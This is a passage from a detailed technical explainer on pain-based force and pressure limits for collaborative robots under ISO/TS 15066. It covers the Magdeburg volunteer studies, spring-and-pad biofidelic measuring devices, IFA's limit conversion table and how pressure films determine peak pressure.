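The team assumed a workforce that was 70% men and kept ISO's 75th percentile, so x = 0.7 and q = 0.75. Since ln(0.75/0.25) is 1.10, the three terms are 4.77, 0.154 and 0.220. They add up to 5.144, so y = e^5.144, or about 171 N. The team rounded this to a proposed limit of 170 N.

For a workforce made up only of women, x is 0 and the same percentile gives 147 N. For men only, it gives 183 N. Solving the formula for q shows who would feel pain at a given force:

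q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x)/α)).

At 170 N, about 86% of women and 67% of men would have begun to feel pain. A limit based on a mostly male workforce therefore protects women less. The size of this gap is uncertain because the difference between men and women narrowly missed statistical significance in the blunt impact test on the forearm (p = 0.058). The team included the difference because it was significant in both tests with the hard square at the same location.

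A stricter percentile would lower the limit. By the same formula, and for the same 70% male workforce, a quarter of people would feel pain at about 110 N and one in ten at 89 N, roughly half the proposed value.

ISO's present limit for an impact on the lower arm is 320 N. According to the formula, 98% of men and 99% of women would feel pain at that force. The estimate is near the edge of the data, where the highest single result was 345 N, and a contact face larger than the 30 mm foam disc might hurt less. Even so, the limit is very unlikely to mark the onset of pain, as expected for a figure derived from injury literature and then doubled.

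### Testing the factor of two

If the multiplier of two were correct everywhere, the measured impact limits would be twice the measured slow-contact limits at every location. The Magdeburg team instead reported ratios from 1.4 to 5.6 for pressure and from 1.1 to 2.7 for force. (Its published pressure limits actually give a slightly different range, from 1.2 at the abdomen to 4.7 at the palm.)

Doubling the slow-contact force limit usually sets the limit for short blows too high. At the team's 75th percentiles, the ratio of short-blow to slow-contact force is below two at 19 of 24 locations. The exceptions are one location just above the elbow and four on the hand, where people tolerate a short blow much better than a slow squeeze. For pressure, doubling gives a cautious limit at 15 of the 24 locations and too high a limit at the other nine, which include the forehead, chest and abdomen. The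 pressure ratios are less reliable because the slow-contact values come from the small control group.

Two is a reasonable middle value for the factor, but the limit being doubled matters more. For the forearm muscle, the measured pressure ratio is about 2.6, so doubling the slow-contact limit should be conservative. But ISO/TS 15066 sets that limit at 180 N/cm², and doubling it gives 360 N/cm², over two and a half times the 140 N/cm² that the Magdeburg team proposed for impacts.

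Separate impact limits would remove the need for a multiplier. They would also avoid a contradiction that Behrens and Pliske found when they compared their impact pressures with the Mainz slow-contact pressures. The impact limit was lower than the slow-contact limit at 18 of the 28 tested locations, which would mean that people tolerate a blow less well than a squeeze. When compared with the control group's slow-contact pressures, the same impact limits were higher at every location.

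### The proposed new limits

Behrens and Pliske proposed a complete set of limits from their own data in 2019. Their limits use the 75th percentile, as ISO's pressure limits do. The table shows the present limit followed by the proposed one.

| Location | Slow: peak pressure (N/cm²) | Slow: force (N) | Impact: peak pressure (N/cm²) | Impact: force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 → 110 | 130 → 100 | no value → 170 | no value → 130 |
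| Abdomen | 140 → 40 | 110 → 60 | 280 → 50 | 220 → 80 |
| Forearm muscle | 180 → 60 | 160 → 100 | 360 → 140 | 320 → 170 |
| Pad of the forefinger (non-dominant) | 270 → 80 | 140 → 160 | 540 → 250 | 280 → 410 |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 190 → 180 | 140 → 140 | 380 → 470 | 280 → 250 |

The team's later formula changed these proposals by at most 20 N or 20 N/cm². The abdomen's limits would fall the most, with its impact pressure limit dropping by more than 80%. But a robot would be allowed to hit a fingertip with a broad surface almost 50% harder than now. For the back of the hand, the impact pressure limit would rise and the other limits would change little. The hand limits matter in practice because, according to DGUV, installations usually have to be designed around trapped hands and lower arms.

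No ISO standard had adopted the proposed limits by mid-2026. The 2025 standard kept the old ones, according to Zanella and colleagues, and the revision of ISO/TS 15066 was still in preparation. The new research has entered practice through a conversion table for contact tests from IFA, the accident insurers' institute formerly called BGIA. The table draws on researched impact limits for 24 body locations, the same number as in the Magdeburg team's final analysis. A company can therefore find different limits in the standard and in the insurers' guidance.

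In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, the Korean group used the same kind of formula and the same percentile as the Magdeburg team, but its limits differed considerably from those of earlier studies because each study had used different contact conditions. The group concluded that researchers need a method for combining the studies before setting definitive limits. This is a good reason not to treat the proposed values as exact, but a weaker reason to keep the present soft-tissue pressures, which disagree with the results from both Magdeburg and Korea.

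### Pain or injury as the criterion

Some researchers think limits should not be set at the onset of pain. Demaitre (2016) reported their main objection in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, published the same month as the ISO specification. They argue that if robots may not cause even slight pain, they have to move so slowly that they become less useful. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so halving the limit for the forearm would also halve the speed at which a given robot arm may approach it.

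The Magdeburg team has made a similar argument, calling for a debate about whether future standards should allow loads closer to the level at which bruises and swellings begin. Early volunteer studies suggest that this level is about three times the load at which pain begins. The team also pointed out that emotions and other factors influence a person's pain threshold, whereas a doctor can observe a bruise.

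The evidence for the factor of three is thin. Behrens and Elkmann describe a pilot study in which a pendulum struck the upper arm, forearm and back of the hand until a bruise or swelling appeared, with more than a week between impacts. They tested three contact shapes, on 14, four and three volunteers. Visual examination missed some injuries that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could reveal, so thresholds judged by eye may be too high. One line on their slides puts the pain thresholds above the injury thresholds, but this is probably a slip, since it contradicts the team's later statements.

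Two impacts from the pilot study show that neither force nor pressure alone predicts how bad an impact is. In one, a 16.5 kg pendulum at 1 m/s produced 928 N but a peak pressure of only 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3 on a visual scale. In the other, at nearly the same mass and speed, the force was only 292 N but the pressure reached 366 N/cm², and the rating was 4. Behrens and Elkmann found that power density, the energy delivered per unit of area and time, gave injury thresholds that did not depend on the shape of the contact face. Power density could eventually be a better basis for an injury limit, but establishing one for the whole body would require far more than 21 test places.

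Larger injury studies are hard to run because they involve hurting people. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) instead reports initial experiments on surrogates for the human hand. Such tests can exceed what an ethics committee would allow with volunteers, but researchers then have to show that the surrogate bruises or breaks as a hand does.

DGUV takes the opposing view. It treats the pain threshold as a sign that mechanical overload is beginning, and uses it as the accepted limit for strain. A limit at slight pain is meant to leave workers a margin before injury, even if they bruise more easily than the volunteers. Park and colleagues likewise assumed that pain begins below the level of mild injury. The assumption held in most tests, but the few bruises in Mainz show that the margin can disappear when someone is pressed repeatedly.

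A limit at the onset of injury would also permit a lot of pain. Han and colleagues tested men who could bear at most about four times the force at which they first felt pain. If injury begins at three times the pain threshold, an injury-based limit would allow about three quarters of the most force people can bear. This comparison is rough, because the factor of three comes mainly from impacts, while Han and colleagues pressed slowly on young men. Still, few workers would accept such contacts as a normal part of the job.

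Part of this dispute rests on a misunderstanding of the present limits. The 320 N limit for an impact on the lower arm is almost twice the 170 N at which three quarters of people have begun to feel pain, but less than three times that force, which would be 510 N. The limit for blunt impacts on the arm therefore already falls between pain and the estimated onset of injury. The complaint that pain limits make robots slow applies more to the proposed limits than to the ones in force.

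A compromise is to make the limit depend on how often a contact happens. ISO's unfinished draft on moving machinery does this for all parts of the body up to the shoulders. Impacts that can happen any number of times must stay below the pain limit, which the draft sets at 44 N and 56 N/cm². Impacts of up to 120 N and 150 N/cm² are acceptable if they can happen to the same person no more than once a day, even though they may cause minor bruising. For slow contacts, the corresponding force limits are 22 and 43 N.

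These values are much stricter than those in ISO/TS 15066, partly because the draft assumes a very small contact area. The draft's force limits are roughly its pressure limits multiplied by 0.8 cm², the smallest area it considers. A broad, padded robot arm would therefore gain little from its padding. The once-a-day rule would also be hard to apply to a robot that works beside several people, because the integrator would have to show in advance how often the arm could hit each of them.

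## How a spring and a rubber pad imitate a body part

A force limit is only useful if the tester knows how stiff the struck object is. Stiffness is the force needed to compress something by one millimetre, in N/mm. A robot arm that hits a cushion slows down over a longer distance than one that hits a steel block at the same speed, so the force is much lower. The measuring device therefore has to give way about as much as the body part it represents. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, warn that tests with the new pain limits but the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers.

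### Inside the device

Most devices on the market share one layout. The robot first touches a pressure film, which lies on a rubber pad. The pad covers a metal impact plate, which slides on guides and presses against a spring. A load cell, which is an electronic force sensor, sits behind the spring, and a rigid housing sits behind the load cell. The tester fixes the housing in place.

When a gripper hits the device, the pad flattens, the plate moves back and the spring shortens. The pad and the spring lie one behind the other, so the same force passes through both and reaches the load cell, apart from a small part that accelerates the plate. Their compressions add up, which makes the pair softer than either one alone. For a spring of stiffness C and a pad of stiffness P, the combined stiffness is

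C* = C × P / (C + P).

Behrens and Zimmermann measured a stiffness of 130 N/mm for their pad. With a 75 N/mm spring, the formula gives a combined stiffness of about 47.6 N/mm. At 100 N, the pad compresses by 0.8 mm and the spring by 1.3 mm.

*Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) reports that the maximum force commercial devices can measure ranges from 300 to 1,000 N. The load cell takes at least 1,000 readings a second, and a filter suppresses oscillations above 100 Hz. The moving parts weigh between a few hundred grams and 2 kg, depending on the model.

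Makers specify the pad by its thickness and its Shore A hardness, a scale based on how far a small pin sinks into the rubber. A pad with a value of 70 is about as hard as a car tyre, and one with a value of 10 is very soft. Pads with the same Shore value can still differ. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three commercial devices whose softest pads were all nominally Shore 10, and the one made of foam was clearly softer than the two made of rubber. Pads also compressed further when the striking object had a rounded face with a radius of 25 mm than when it was a flat disc 50 mm across, especially if the pads were soft.

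### The first instruments

IFA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each presented such a device at the same conference in Montreal in October 2012. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes the NIST device as a prototype that reproduced the stiffness of different body regions and measured both static and dynamic forces. The stiffness values came from drafts of ISO/TS 15066, which had taken them from BGIA's survey of the literature.

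Ottersbach and Huelke (2012) explain the German design in *Konzept und Realisierung eines biofidelen Messgeräts*. In pressure tests on volunteers, the force rose in a nearly straight line at some points on the body, and gently and then steeply at others. The designers reduced these curves to two slopes for each of 15 body regions, one for the pad and one for the spring. They considered a more complex model impractical for companies to use.

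The instrument, called KDMG-KOLROBOT, measured forces up to 300 N on a plate 160 mm square. A second version had a fork at the side that fitted into narrow gaps, such as the space between the fingers of a gripper. IFA completed the project in January 2014, according to its *Development of a force/pressure gauge*. A German company now sells the instrument under licence from IFA.

A fixed instrument cannot recoil as a hand in mid-air does, so the German designers corrected the reading in software. The tester entered the struck point and the person's posture, and the program lowered the reading to account for the body's inertia. It raised the reading if the body part was moving towards the robot. Fraunhofer IFF derived the inertia corrections from pendulum tests on volunteers. Under DGUV's 2017 guidance, testers also fix the device for impacts in free space, but they use the measured peak directly.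 ISO's draft measurement specification covers both fixed devices, whose readings are converted, and devices whose measuring unit can move.

DGUV's guidance also specified a spring and a pad for each of the 12 body regions, which required nine different springs and three pads. The hand needed a 75 N/mm spring, the thigh a 50 N/mm spring with a 14 mm pad of Shore 30, and the abdomen a 10 N/mm spring with a 21 mm pad of Shore 10. To follow the guidance, a company would have had to keep changing springs or buy a separate device for each one. According to IFA's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots*, companies often measured with only the two hardest springs. IFA also concluded from the Magdeburg volunteer data that the prescribed combinations imitated some body regions poorly, so it worked with Fraunhofer IFF to derive new stiffness values from the same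 impacts that had produced the proposed limits.

### Building a response corridor

A response corridor is a band of force-against-deformation curves recorded from a group of people at one body location. Crash researchers use these corridors to check that a dummy deforms as a person would. For robot tests, the designer uses the corridor to look for a spring that compresses as far as the flesh does at each force.

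Behrens and Zimmermann could use only part of the Magdeburg data, the pendulum impacts with the 14 mm aluminium square. They left out the impacts with the foam disc because the foam also compressed, and the sensor could not separate its deformation from that of the tissue. They also left out the slow tests, which gave flatter curves, probably because soft tissue resists fast deformation more strongly. A device built from the pendulum data is stiffer than one built from the slow tests and tends to read higher, so it is the cautious choice.

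Combining the curves of different people is harder than it looks, because each curve ends at a different peak. An older technique from crash research scaled every curve by its greatest depth. When the team tried this, the top of the corridor did not match the pain limits calculated from the same impacts. They scaled the force instead:

F*(t) = F(t) / F_peak.

Each curve then runs from 0 to 1. At every level, the team collected the force and depth from all the tests. Suppose the force peaked at 100 N in one test and at 160 N in another. For the 50% level, the team would take the depth at 50 N from the first test and the depth at 80 N from the second. The team fitted a log-normal distribution to the forces at each level, and another to the depths, and read off the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The medians form the middle of the corridor, and the other percentiles form its edges. At the 100%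 level, the forces are the peaks, so the top of the corridor has to agree with the limits.

Behrens and Zimmermann chose a target curve for the device that combines the median depth with the 75th percentile of force, the percentile used for the limits, instead of following the middle of the corridor. This makes the target stiffer than the typical volunteer, because the force at each level is above the median while the depth is the same. For blunt impacts on the forearm, the 75th percentile of the pain threshold is about a quarter above the median, so the target is probably stiffer by a similar amount.

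The square causes pain at a lower force than the disc, so the forearm curve ended at 118 N, below the proposed limit of 170 N for a blunt impact. The team therefore multiplied all the forces on the curve by 170/118, or 1.44, and left the depths unchanged. This raised the slopes by the same factor, so nearly a third of the forearm's published stiffness comes from the scaling.

The team justified this step with a study that Fraunhofer IFF did for Panasonic in 2019. In that study, contact faces of different sizes caused pain at different forces but at similar depths, which suggests that pain depends on how far the tissue deforms. The slow tests by Lucas and colleagues do not fit this explanation, because their largest square caused pain at a lower force than the middle-sized one. A larger rigid face needs more force to reach the same depth, so the men must have felt pain at a smaller depth with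 the largest square. That study was small and did not use impacts, but it makes the scaling less certain.

### Two slopes for each body part

Most of the curves have a soft start, called the toe, followed by a steeper and nearly straight section. Behrens and Zimmermann replaced each curve with two straight lines that meet at a depth d_T and a force F_T:

F = c₁d up to d_T,
F = F_T + c₂(d − d_T) beyond it.

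A computer program found the two slopes and the meeting point that gave the smallest squared error. For the forearm muscle, the first slope is 6.4 N/mm up to a depth of 6.6 mm, where the force reaches 42 N. The second slope is 20.9 N/mm up to the limit of 170 N.

The next table compares some of these slopes with BGIA's older constants, as listed in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015). All values are in N/mm.

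| Location | First slope | Second slope | Older constant for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 90.1 | 232.6 | 150 |
| Breastbone | 10.9 | 25.6 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 1.1 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Forearm muscle | 6.4 | 20.9 | 40 |
| Back of the hand | 28.2 | 48.0 | 75 |
| Thigh muscle | 4.4 | 12.3 | 50 |
| Shin | 38.7 | 143.5 | 60 |
| Calf muscle | 5.5 | 14.6 | 60 |

The old constant for the breastbone was almost exactly right, but most of the others were far off, partly because a single value covered a whole region. The lower leg had a constant of 60 N/mm, but the shin is ten times as stiff as the calf muscle behind it, and neither is close to 60 N/mm.

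The new slopes also have weaknesses. Some body parts, such as the upper arm and the shin, moved slightly during the impacts because the straps could not hold them still. The equipment had only one position sensor, so it recorded this movement as deformation. The team noticed that the movement began only after the straight section of the curve, and chose by hand where that section ended. This probably removed most of the error, but it made the slopes depend partly on the team's judgement.

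Behrens and Zimmermann say they estimated the neck muscle's slopes by multiplying those of the chewing muscle by 1.2. The first slope fits this description, but the second is 1.43 times that of the chewing muscle (22.9 against 16.0 N/mm), as if they had applied the factor twice. A factor of 1.2 would lead to the same spring, so the slip makes little practical difference.

### Matching the slopes to five springs

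Copying both slopes exactly would require a spring behind a very soft layer, but the pressure film wrinkles on a soft surface and then shows false peaks. The softest pad that kept the film smooth in the team's tests was 7 mm thick with a Shore A hardness of 70. That pad is far too stiff to imitate the first slope of any curve, so the team matched only the second.

They considered five commercially available springs. To find the combined stiffness of each spring and the pad, they pressed the aluminium square into the device at 1 mm/s until the force reached 500 N.

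| Spring alone (N/mm) | Spring with pad (N/mm) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 |
| 25 | 21.0 |
| 40 | 30.6 |
| 75 | 47.5 |
| 150 | 73.9 |

Adding the pad hardly changes the overall stiffness with the softest spring but halves it with the hardest. The formula for the combined stiffness agrees with the first four values to within 0.1 N/mm. For the hardest spring it gives 69.6 N/mm instead of 73.9, which is close enough for most purposes.

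These values apply to a contact the size of the square. A larger face spreads the load over more of the pad, which compresses less, so the device becomes stiffer and gives a higher reading. Behrens and Zimmermann consider the values for the square cautious for this reason. But they question whether the square was the right contact body, since they had already scaled the slopes to represent a blunt contact.

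The team then assigned each body location to the spring with the smallest relative error. The body part could be at most 25% stiffer than the device, because a device that is too soft reads too low, but the team set no limit on how much softer it could be. The 25 N/mm spring represents the forearm muscle, which has a stiffness of 20.9 N/mm, as well as the shoulder joint, the chewing muscle and the calf, among others.

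Using fewer springs would make testing cheaper. Going from five springs to two (25 and 150 N/mm) raises the total squared error from 2.60 to 3.00, and four are almost as good as five. Behrens and Zimmermann still recommend all five. Using all five helps most clearly with the palm and the back of the hand, which would otherwise share the hardest spring with the forehead.

### Where the match fails

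The effect of a wrong stiffness on the reading follows from the energy of the collision. A spring of stiffness k that reaches a force F has absorbed the energy F²/(2k). If the robot delivers a fixed energy E, the peak force is

F = √(2Ek).

Force is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a device four times as stiff as the body part would measure twice the force a person would feel. This is a rough estimate, because it ignores the body part's lower stiffness at the start of compression and treats the arm as a moving mass with no motor driving it.

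| Location | Second slope (N/mm) | Assigned spring, with pad (N/mm) | Estimated error in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 232.6 | 73.9 | 44% too low |
| Shin | 143.5 | 73.9 | 28% too low |
| End joint of the forefinger | 89.2 | 73.9 | 9% too low |
| Back of the hand | 48.0 | 47.5 | under 1% |
| Forearm muscle | 20.9 | 21.0 | under 1% |
| Calf muscle | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20% too high |
| Thigh muscle | 12.3 | 21.0 | 31% too high |
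| Abdomen | 1.7 | 9.3 | 134% too high |

The match is good for the forearm muscle and the back of the hand, where contact is most likely. For the forehead and the shin, the device reads dangerously low. If it reads 130 N, the proposed limit for an impact on the forehead, the force on a real forehead would be about 230 N. If it reads 270 N, the limit for the shin, the force on a real shin would be about 375 N. Including the soft toe reduces these errors by only two or three percentage points.

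A harder spring would not solve the problem. Two springs in series are always softer than the softer of the two, so the device can never exceed the pad's 130 N/mm, and both the forehead and the shin are stiffer than that. A broad, flat contact helps because it stiffens the pad. If the pad did not compress at all, the 150 N/mm spring would suit the shin, but the reading for the forehead would still be about 20% too low.

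Both locations break the team's 25% rule. The forehead is more than three times as stiff as its assigned device, and the shin is almost twice as stiff. Behrens and Zimmermann do not discuss these mismatches. They mention three locations with errors above 25%. Judging by the published slopes, these must be the abdomen, thigh and calf, where the device is too stiff and so errs on the safe side. The total error of 2.60 cannot include the forehead either, because by the team's formula the forehead alone would contribute 4.6. Behrens and Zimmermann state that a device is acceptable only if its curve matches or lies above the body part's. By this standard, none of the five springs is acceptable for the forehead with this pad and a contact the size of the square.

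Other precautions cover part of this gap. DGUV tells integrators to keep the head out of the robot's reach, and a robot on a workbench rarely gets near a shin. The risk is greater when the arm is on a mobile base, or when an integrator measures a possible contact with the head and trusts the result.

The error for the abdomen reduces productivity instead. The device would read about 187 N for an impact that would load a real abdomen with 80 N, the proposed limit. To bring the reading down to 80 N, the integrator would have to slow the robot to about 43% of the speed that the abdomen could tolerate. At 80 N, the abdomen would sink in by 54 mm, whereas the device compresses by less than 9 mm.

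### Converting the limit instead of changing the spring

A company can use one device instead of buying five if it adjusts the limit for each body part. *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (IFA, 2022) explains a spreadsheet that IFA published for this purpose. The spreadsheet calculates the reading at which the device has absorbed as much energy as the body part would at its own limit.

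It counts only the energy absorbed above the detection threshold, the force at which the robot's controller registers a contact. The user can set this threshold to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 N, and the default is 50 N.

For the forearm muscle, the limit is 170 N and the second slope is 20.9 N/mm. Between 50 and 170 N, the tissue compresses by another 120/20.9 = 5.74 mm. The average force over this distance is 110 N, so the absorbed energy is

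E = 110 N × 5.74 mm ≈ 632 mJ.

Suppose the company owns a device with a 75 N/mm spring, which has a stiffness of about 47.6 N/mm with the pad. The device has to absorb the same 632 mJ after the force passes 50 N:

F_new = √(50² + 2 × 47.6 × 632) ≈ 250 N.

The tester may accept readings of up to 250 N on this stiff device because a reading of 250 N represents the same energy as 170 N on the forearm. The limit stays at 170 N with a 25 N/mm spring, because that device already matches the forearm, and falls to about 120 N with the 10 N/mm spring.

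The limit also depends on the detection threshold. For the same 75 N/mm device, it would be about 274 N with a threshold of zero, partly because the calculation then includes the soft toe, and about 230 N with a threshold of 100 N. An integrator who enters the wrong threshold can therefore shift the limit by 20 N or more without changing the robot.

The conversion can also correct errors on the unsafe side. On the hardest device, the same formula lowers the forehead limit from 130 N to about 83 N and the shin limit from 270 N to about 190 N. A tester who uses these lower limits would no longer pass a robot merely because the device is too soft.

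A robot could hit any part of an arm, so the tester has to use the lowest converted limit in the region. In IFA's example, an integrator tests a workplace where the robot might hit hands and arms. On the 25 N/mm device, the limit for the arm is 150 N. According to the formula, this value comes from the upper arm bone rather than the forearm muscle. On the 75 N/mm device, the limit for the hand is 250 N, which comes from the back of the hand. The forearm's converted value is also 250 N, but this is a coincidence.

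The table converts pressure limits in the same way and then divides the force by an area. For the aluminium square, IFA uses 0.85 cm², less than half its actual area, because the load is concentrated on part of the face. The forearm curve ended at 118 N before scaling, and 118/0.85 gives 139 N/cm², close to the Magdeburg team's proposed impact limit of 140 N/cm². Users can choose an average pressure over 1.2 cm² instead of the peak.

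### When the conversion misleads

IFA calls the converted limits idealised reference values and warns that converting between very different stiffnesses is possible but "biomechanically not always helpful". For example, the abdomen has a limit of 80 N, but the formula would permit a reading of about 334 N on the 75 N/mm device. After detection, the robot would push the device in by 6 mm but a real abdomen by almost 18 mm. The formula assumes that the robot delivers the same energy in both cases, but a motor that is still pushing adds energy with every extra millimetre, so the real abdomen could receive much more.

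IFA similarly reports from its own experience that the effective mass of many robots increases in softer contacts, and that measurements with softer devices may therefore be more reliable. If the effective mass does increase, switching to a softer device reduces the force by less than the square-root rule predicts.

DGUV similarly wrote in 2017 that changing the spring had altered the measured forces only slightly. It therefore allowed testers to use only the 75 N/mm spring, as the worst case, provided the robot could not reach the head or neck. But the square-root rule predicts a reading about 50% higher with the 75 N/mm spring than with the 25 N/mm one. DGUV published no data with its remark, so the size of the discrepancy is unknown.

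The discrepancy matters because a robot could pass under the conversion table and still exceed the forearm limit. Suppose a robot produces 240 N on the 75 N/mm device. It passes, since the converted limit for the forearm is 250 N. But if the spring makes little difference, the same robot might produce 220 N on the 25 N/mm device, where the limit is 170 N. In that case, it would have been safer to apply the 170 N limit to the first reading without converting it.

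IFA advises measuring at least twice, once with a hard device and once with a soft one. This is sensible because the table doesn't account for how the robot's controller reacts. In the example above, the second measurement would reveal the problem. IFA also warns that companies that use only the hardest springs may set their robots' safety parameters badly and expose people to more than the permitted load. The likely reason is that the force on a stiff device rises quickly and triggers the robot's stop early, while soft tissue lets the arm travel further before the stop is triggered. Without this early stop, a stiff device should read too high.

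When IFA tried the new approach on several robots, lightweight ones reached up to 400 mm/s for blunt contact with the hand and arm. Heavier robots and those with sharper edges had to move more slowly.

### An inaccurate surrogate

Behrens and Zimmermann conclude that a device with a spring and a soft layer "will always be an inaccurate surrogate for humans". Each simplification makes the device easier to use but reduces the speed at which a robot can pass the test. For example, because the device's response lacks the toe, it has absorbed only about 690 mJ at 170 N, while a real forearm has absorbed about 790 mJ. Since energy grows with the square of speed, a robot would have to move about 6% more slowly to pass. This small loss of speed is worth accepting for a usable pressure reading, and the error is on the safe side. Behrens and Zimmermann say less about the forehead and the shin, where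 the inaccuracy reduces safety instead of speed.

They propose two remedies. One is to adjust the limits so that the device is allowed to absorb as much energy as the body part, as IFA's table does. The other is to develop pressure sensors that work on a surface that deforms a great deal. The device could then use a softer pad and imitate the toe as well. *Towards the Development of Soft Force and Pressure Sensors* (Case, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2022) describes work at NIST on soft sensors for robot safety. A softer pad would not help with the forehead, which needs a stiffer one.

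*A Variable Stiffness System for Impact Analysis in Collaborative Robotics Applications* (2025), from the University of Ferrara, introduces an impact tester with variable stiffness, intended to replace exchangeable springs. It could reduce the number of devices a company needs, but whoever runs the test would still have to know which stiffness to set.

*Development of Biomechanical Response Curves for the Calibration of Biofidelic Measuring Devices* (Behrens, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) provides curves for 24 body locations. Each curve has a confidence region, which the curves in the 2021 study lacked. A manufacturer can use these regions to see how well the volunteer data support a curve. Behrens and Zimmermann had already suggested that such intervals could define how far a device's response may deviate from the target.

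## How pressure films find the peak pressure

The pressure reading in a contact test is less certain than the force reading because it depends on the type of film, how the film bends and how software processes the image.

### Colour film and electronic film

Colour-changing film, such as Fujifilm's Prescale, is single-use and contains microscopic capsules of a colour-forming liquid. Pressure bursts the capsules, leaving a red stain that is denser where the pressure was higher. After the contact, a scanner measures the stain's density and software converts it into pressure.

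Electronic film, such as Tekscan's, contains a grid of fine conductors with a pressure-sensitive layer between them. Each point where two conductors cross acts as a small pressure sensor, called a cell, and a computer reads the whole grid many times a second. IFA built both kinds of film into its first measuring device.

Düngler's master's thesis, *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration (MRK)* (2022), describes collision tests of an ABB robot arm in which colour film played a large part. The table compares that film with the electronic films in IFA's device and in the Magdeburg volunteer tests.

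| | Colour film | Electronic film |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a contact | One image of the highest pressure at each point | A series of images |
| Range | 50 to 300 N/cm² (Düngler) | Up to 1,200 N/cm² (Magdeburg) |
| Resolution | Depends on the scanner: 0.13 mm at 200 dots per inch | Cells smaller than 1 mm² (IFA) |
| Images per second | Not applicable | Up to 700 (IFA), 2,070 (Magdeburg) |
| Stated error | ±10% of the film's maximum | Up to 10% |

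Electronic film is fast enough for most impacts. In the Korean pendulum tests, the force took at least 29 milliseconds to peak, so a film recording 700 images a second would capture about 20 images in that time.

The stated error of colour film is 10 per cent of its maximum pressure. For a film with a maximum of 300 N/cm², that is 30 N/cm² anywhere in the range, so a true pressure of 60 N/cm² could give a reading anywhere from 30 to 90 N/cm². COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) therefore tells testers to choose the most sensitive film that does not reach its upper limit. If the film reaches its limit at any point, the true pressure there could be higher by any amount.

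Düngler repeated the same collision seven times and measured 107, 117, 137, 145, 176, 150 and 128 N/cm². The readings varied by about ±12% of the film's maximum, or about ±25% of a typical reading. They rose steadily and then fell, which suggests a cause other than chance. Düngler suspected something like the scanner's temperature. COVR warns that colour films are also sensitive to room temperature and humidity.

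COVR specifies three repeats and uses the highest result to decide whether the robot passes. The highest pressure in Düngler's first three collisions was 137 N/cm², and in the next three it was 176 N/cm². Against a limit of 140 N/cm², the same robot at the same speed would have passed on the first three collisions and failed on the next three.

### When the peak occurred

A colour film cannot show when the pressure peaked. This matters little in a free collision, for which COVR requires the highest pressure. In a clamping contact, however, the permitted pressure drops from the transient to the quasi-static limit after half a second. COVR uses the film's single value for both phases, so the peak must stay within the lower limit, which can halve the permitted pressure.

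Düngler used the force curve to argue for a less strict approach. Half a second after contact, the force had usually dropped to between 15 and 25 N, even in a collision that had peaked at 390 N. The pressure had presumably dropped too, so the early peak only had to stay below the higher, transient limit. This reasoning fails when a gripper keeps squeezing a finger. Düngler then recommends either using electronic film or keeping the peak below the quasi-static limit.

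### From an image to one number

Software first converts each point's colour density or electrical signal into pressure, using a calibration made with known loads. It then filters out noise. Some laboratories also scale the pressures so that their sum over the contact area matches the force measured by the load cell. The highest remaining value is the peak pressure.

Suppose an electronic film records the following image under the corner of a gripper. Each cell is 1 mm square, and the pressures are in N/cm².

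| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 300 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Each cell covers 0.01 cm², so the total force is 9.6 N. The mean pressure is 60 N/cm² and the peak, in cell B2, is 300 N/cm².

A film with 2 mm cells would average these values in groups of four. The new peak would be 100 N/cm², in the cell covering A1 to B2. If the film lay 1 mm further to the right and 1 mm lower, one cell would cover B2 to C3 and read 140 N/cm², even though the contact and the force are the same in all three cases.

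Smoothing also lowers the peak. The Magdeburg team used a filter that the film's manufacturer recommends, a Gaussian blur over 3 × 3 cells with σ = 2/π. With these settings, each cell keeps about 40% of its own value and takes about 11.6% from each direct neighbour and 3.4% from each diagonal one. For cell B2, this gives

0.40 × 300 + 0.116 × (40 + 40 + 100 + 100) + 0.034 × (20 + 40 + 40 + 60) ≈ 158 N/cm².

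The raw peak is far above ISO's slow-contact limit of 180 N/cm² for the forearm muscle, but the smoothed peak is below it. Scaling can push the smoothed peak back over the limit. If the load cell recorded 12 N for this contact, the software would multiply every pressure by 12/9.6, or 1.25, and the smoothed peak would rise to 197 N/cm².

Scaling suits electronic film better than colour film. A colour film records the highest pressure at each point, even if different points peaked at different moments. Summed over the film's area, these pressures can therefore give a higher force than the collision produced at any one moment, and scaling them down to match the measured force would understate the peak pressure.

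Testers can also smooth the pressure physically. COVR recommends placing a microfibre cloth less than 0.5 mm thick over colour film to stop rough surfaces from producing tiny areas of very high pressure. The cloth might also lower a real peak, such as one from a metal burr that would hurt a person.

### Why the film needs a hard pad

Pressure film bends but does not stretch. In Düngler's tests, an aluminium ball struck the device and sank into the pad. Skin would have stretched around the ball, but the film folded, as paper does when wrapped around a ball. The folds left dark lines that looked like high pressure. Softer pads made this worse because the ball sank deeper.

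Düngler took the reading from the middle of the ball's image, where there were few folds, and treated it as a rough guide. Reading only the middle would be dangerous for a cube, because the pressure is higher at its edges, which leave a dark outline. Some images contained lines that could have come from either folds or higher pressure. Düngler advises testers to ignore a line only if it clearly comes from a fold.

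These folds are why the pad described in the previous section is hard, although a softer one would imitate skin and fat better. A pad is still needed, because a film placed directly on the metal plate gives unusable readings, according to Behrens and Zimmermann.

For a rounded object, a hard pad usually makes the test stricter, because the object sinks in less and touches a smaller area. The standard formula for a hard ball of radius R pressed into a thick elastic material with force F gives a peak pressure of

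p₀ = (6FE² / π³R²)^(1/3),

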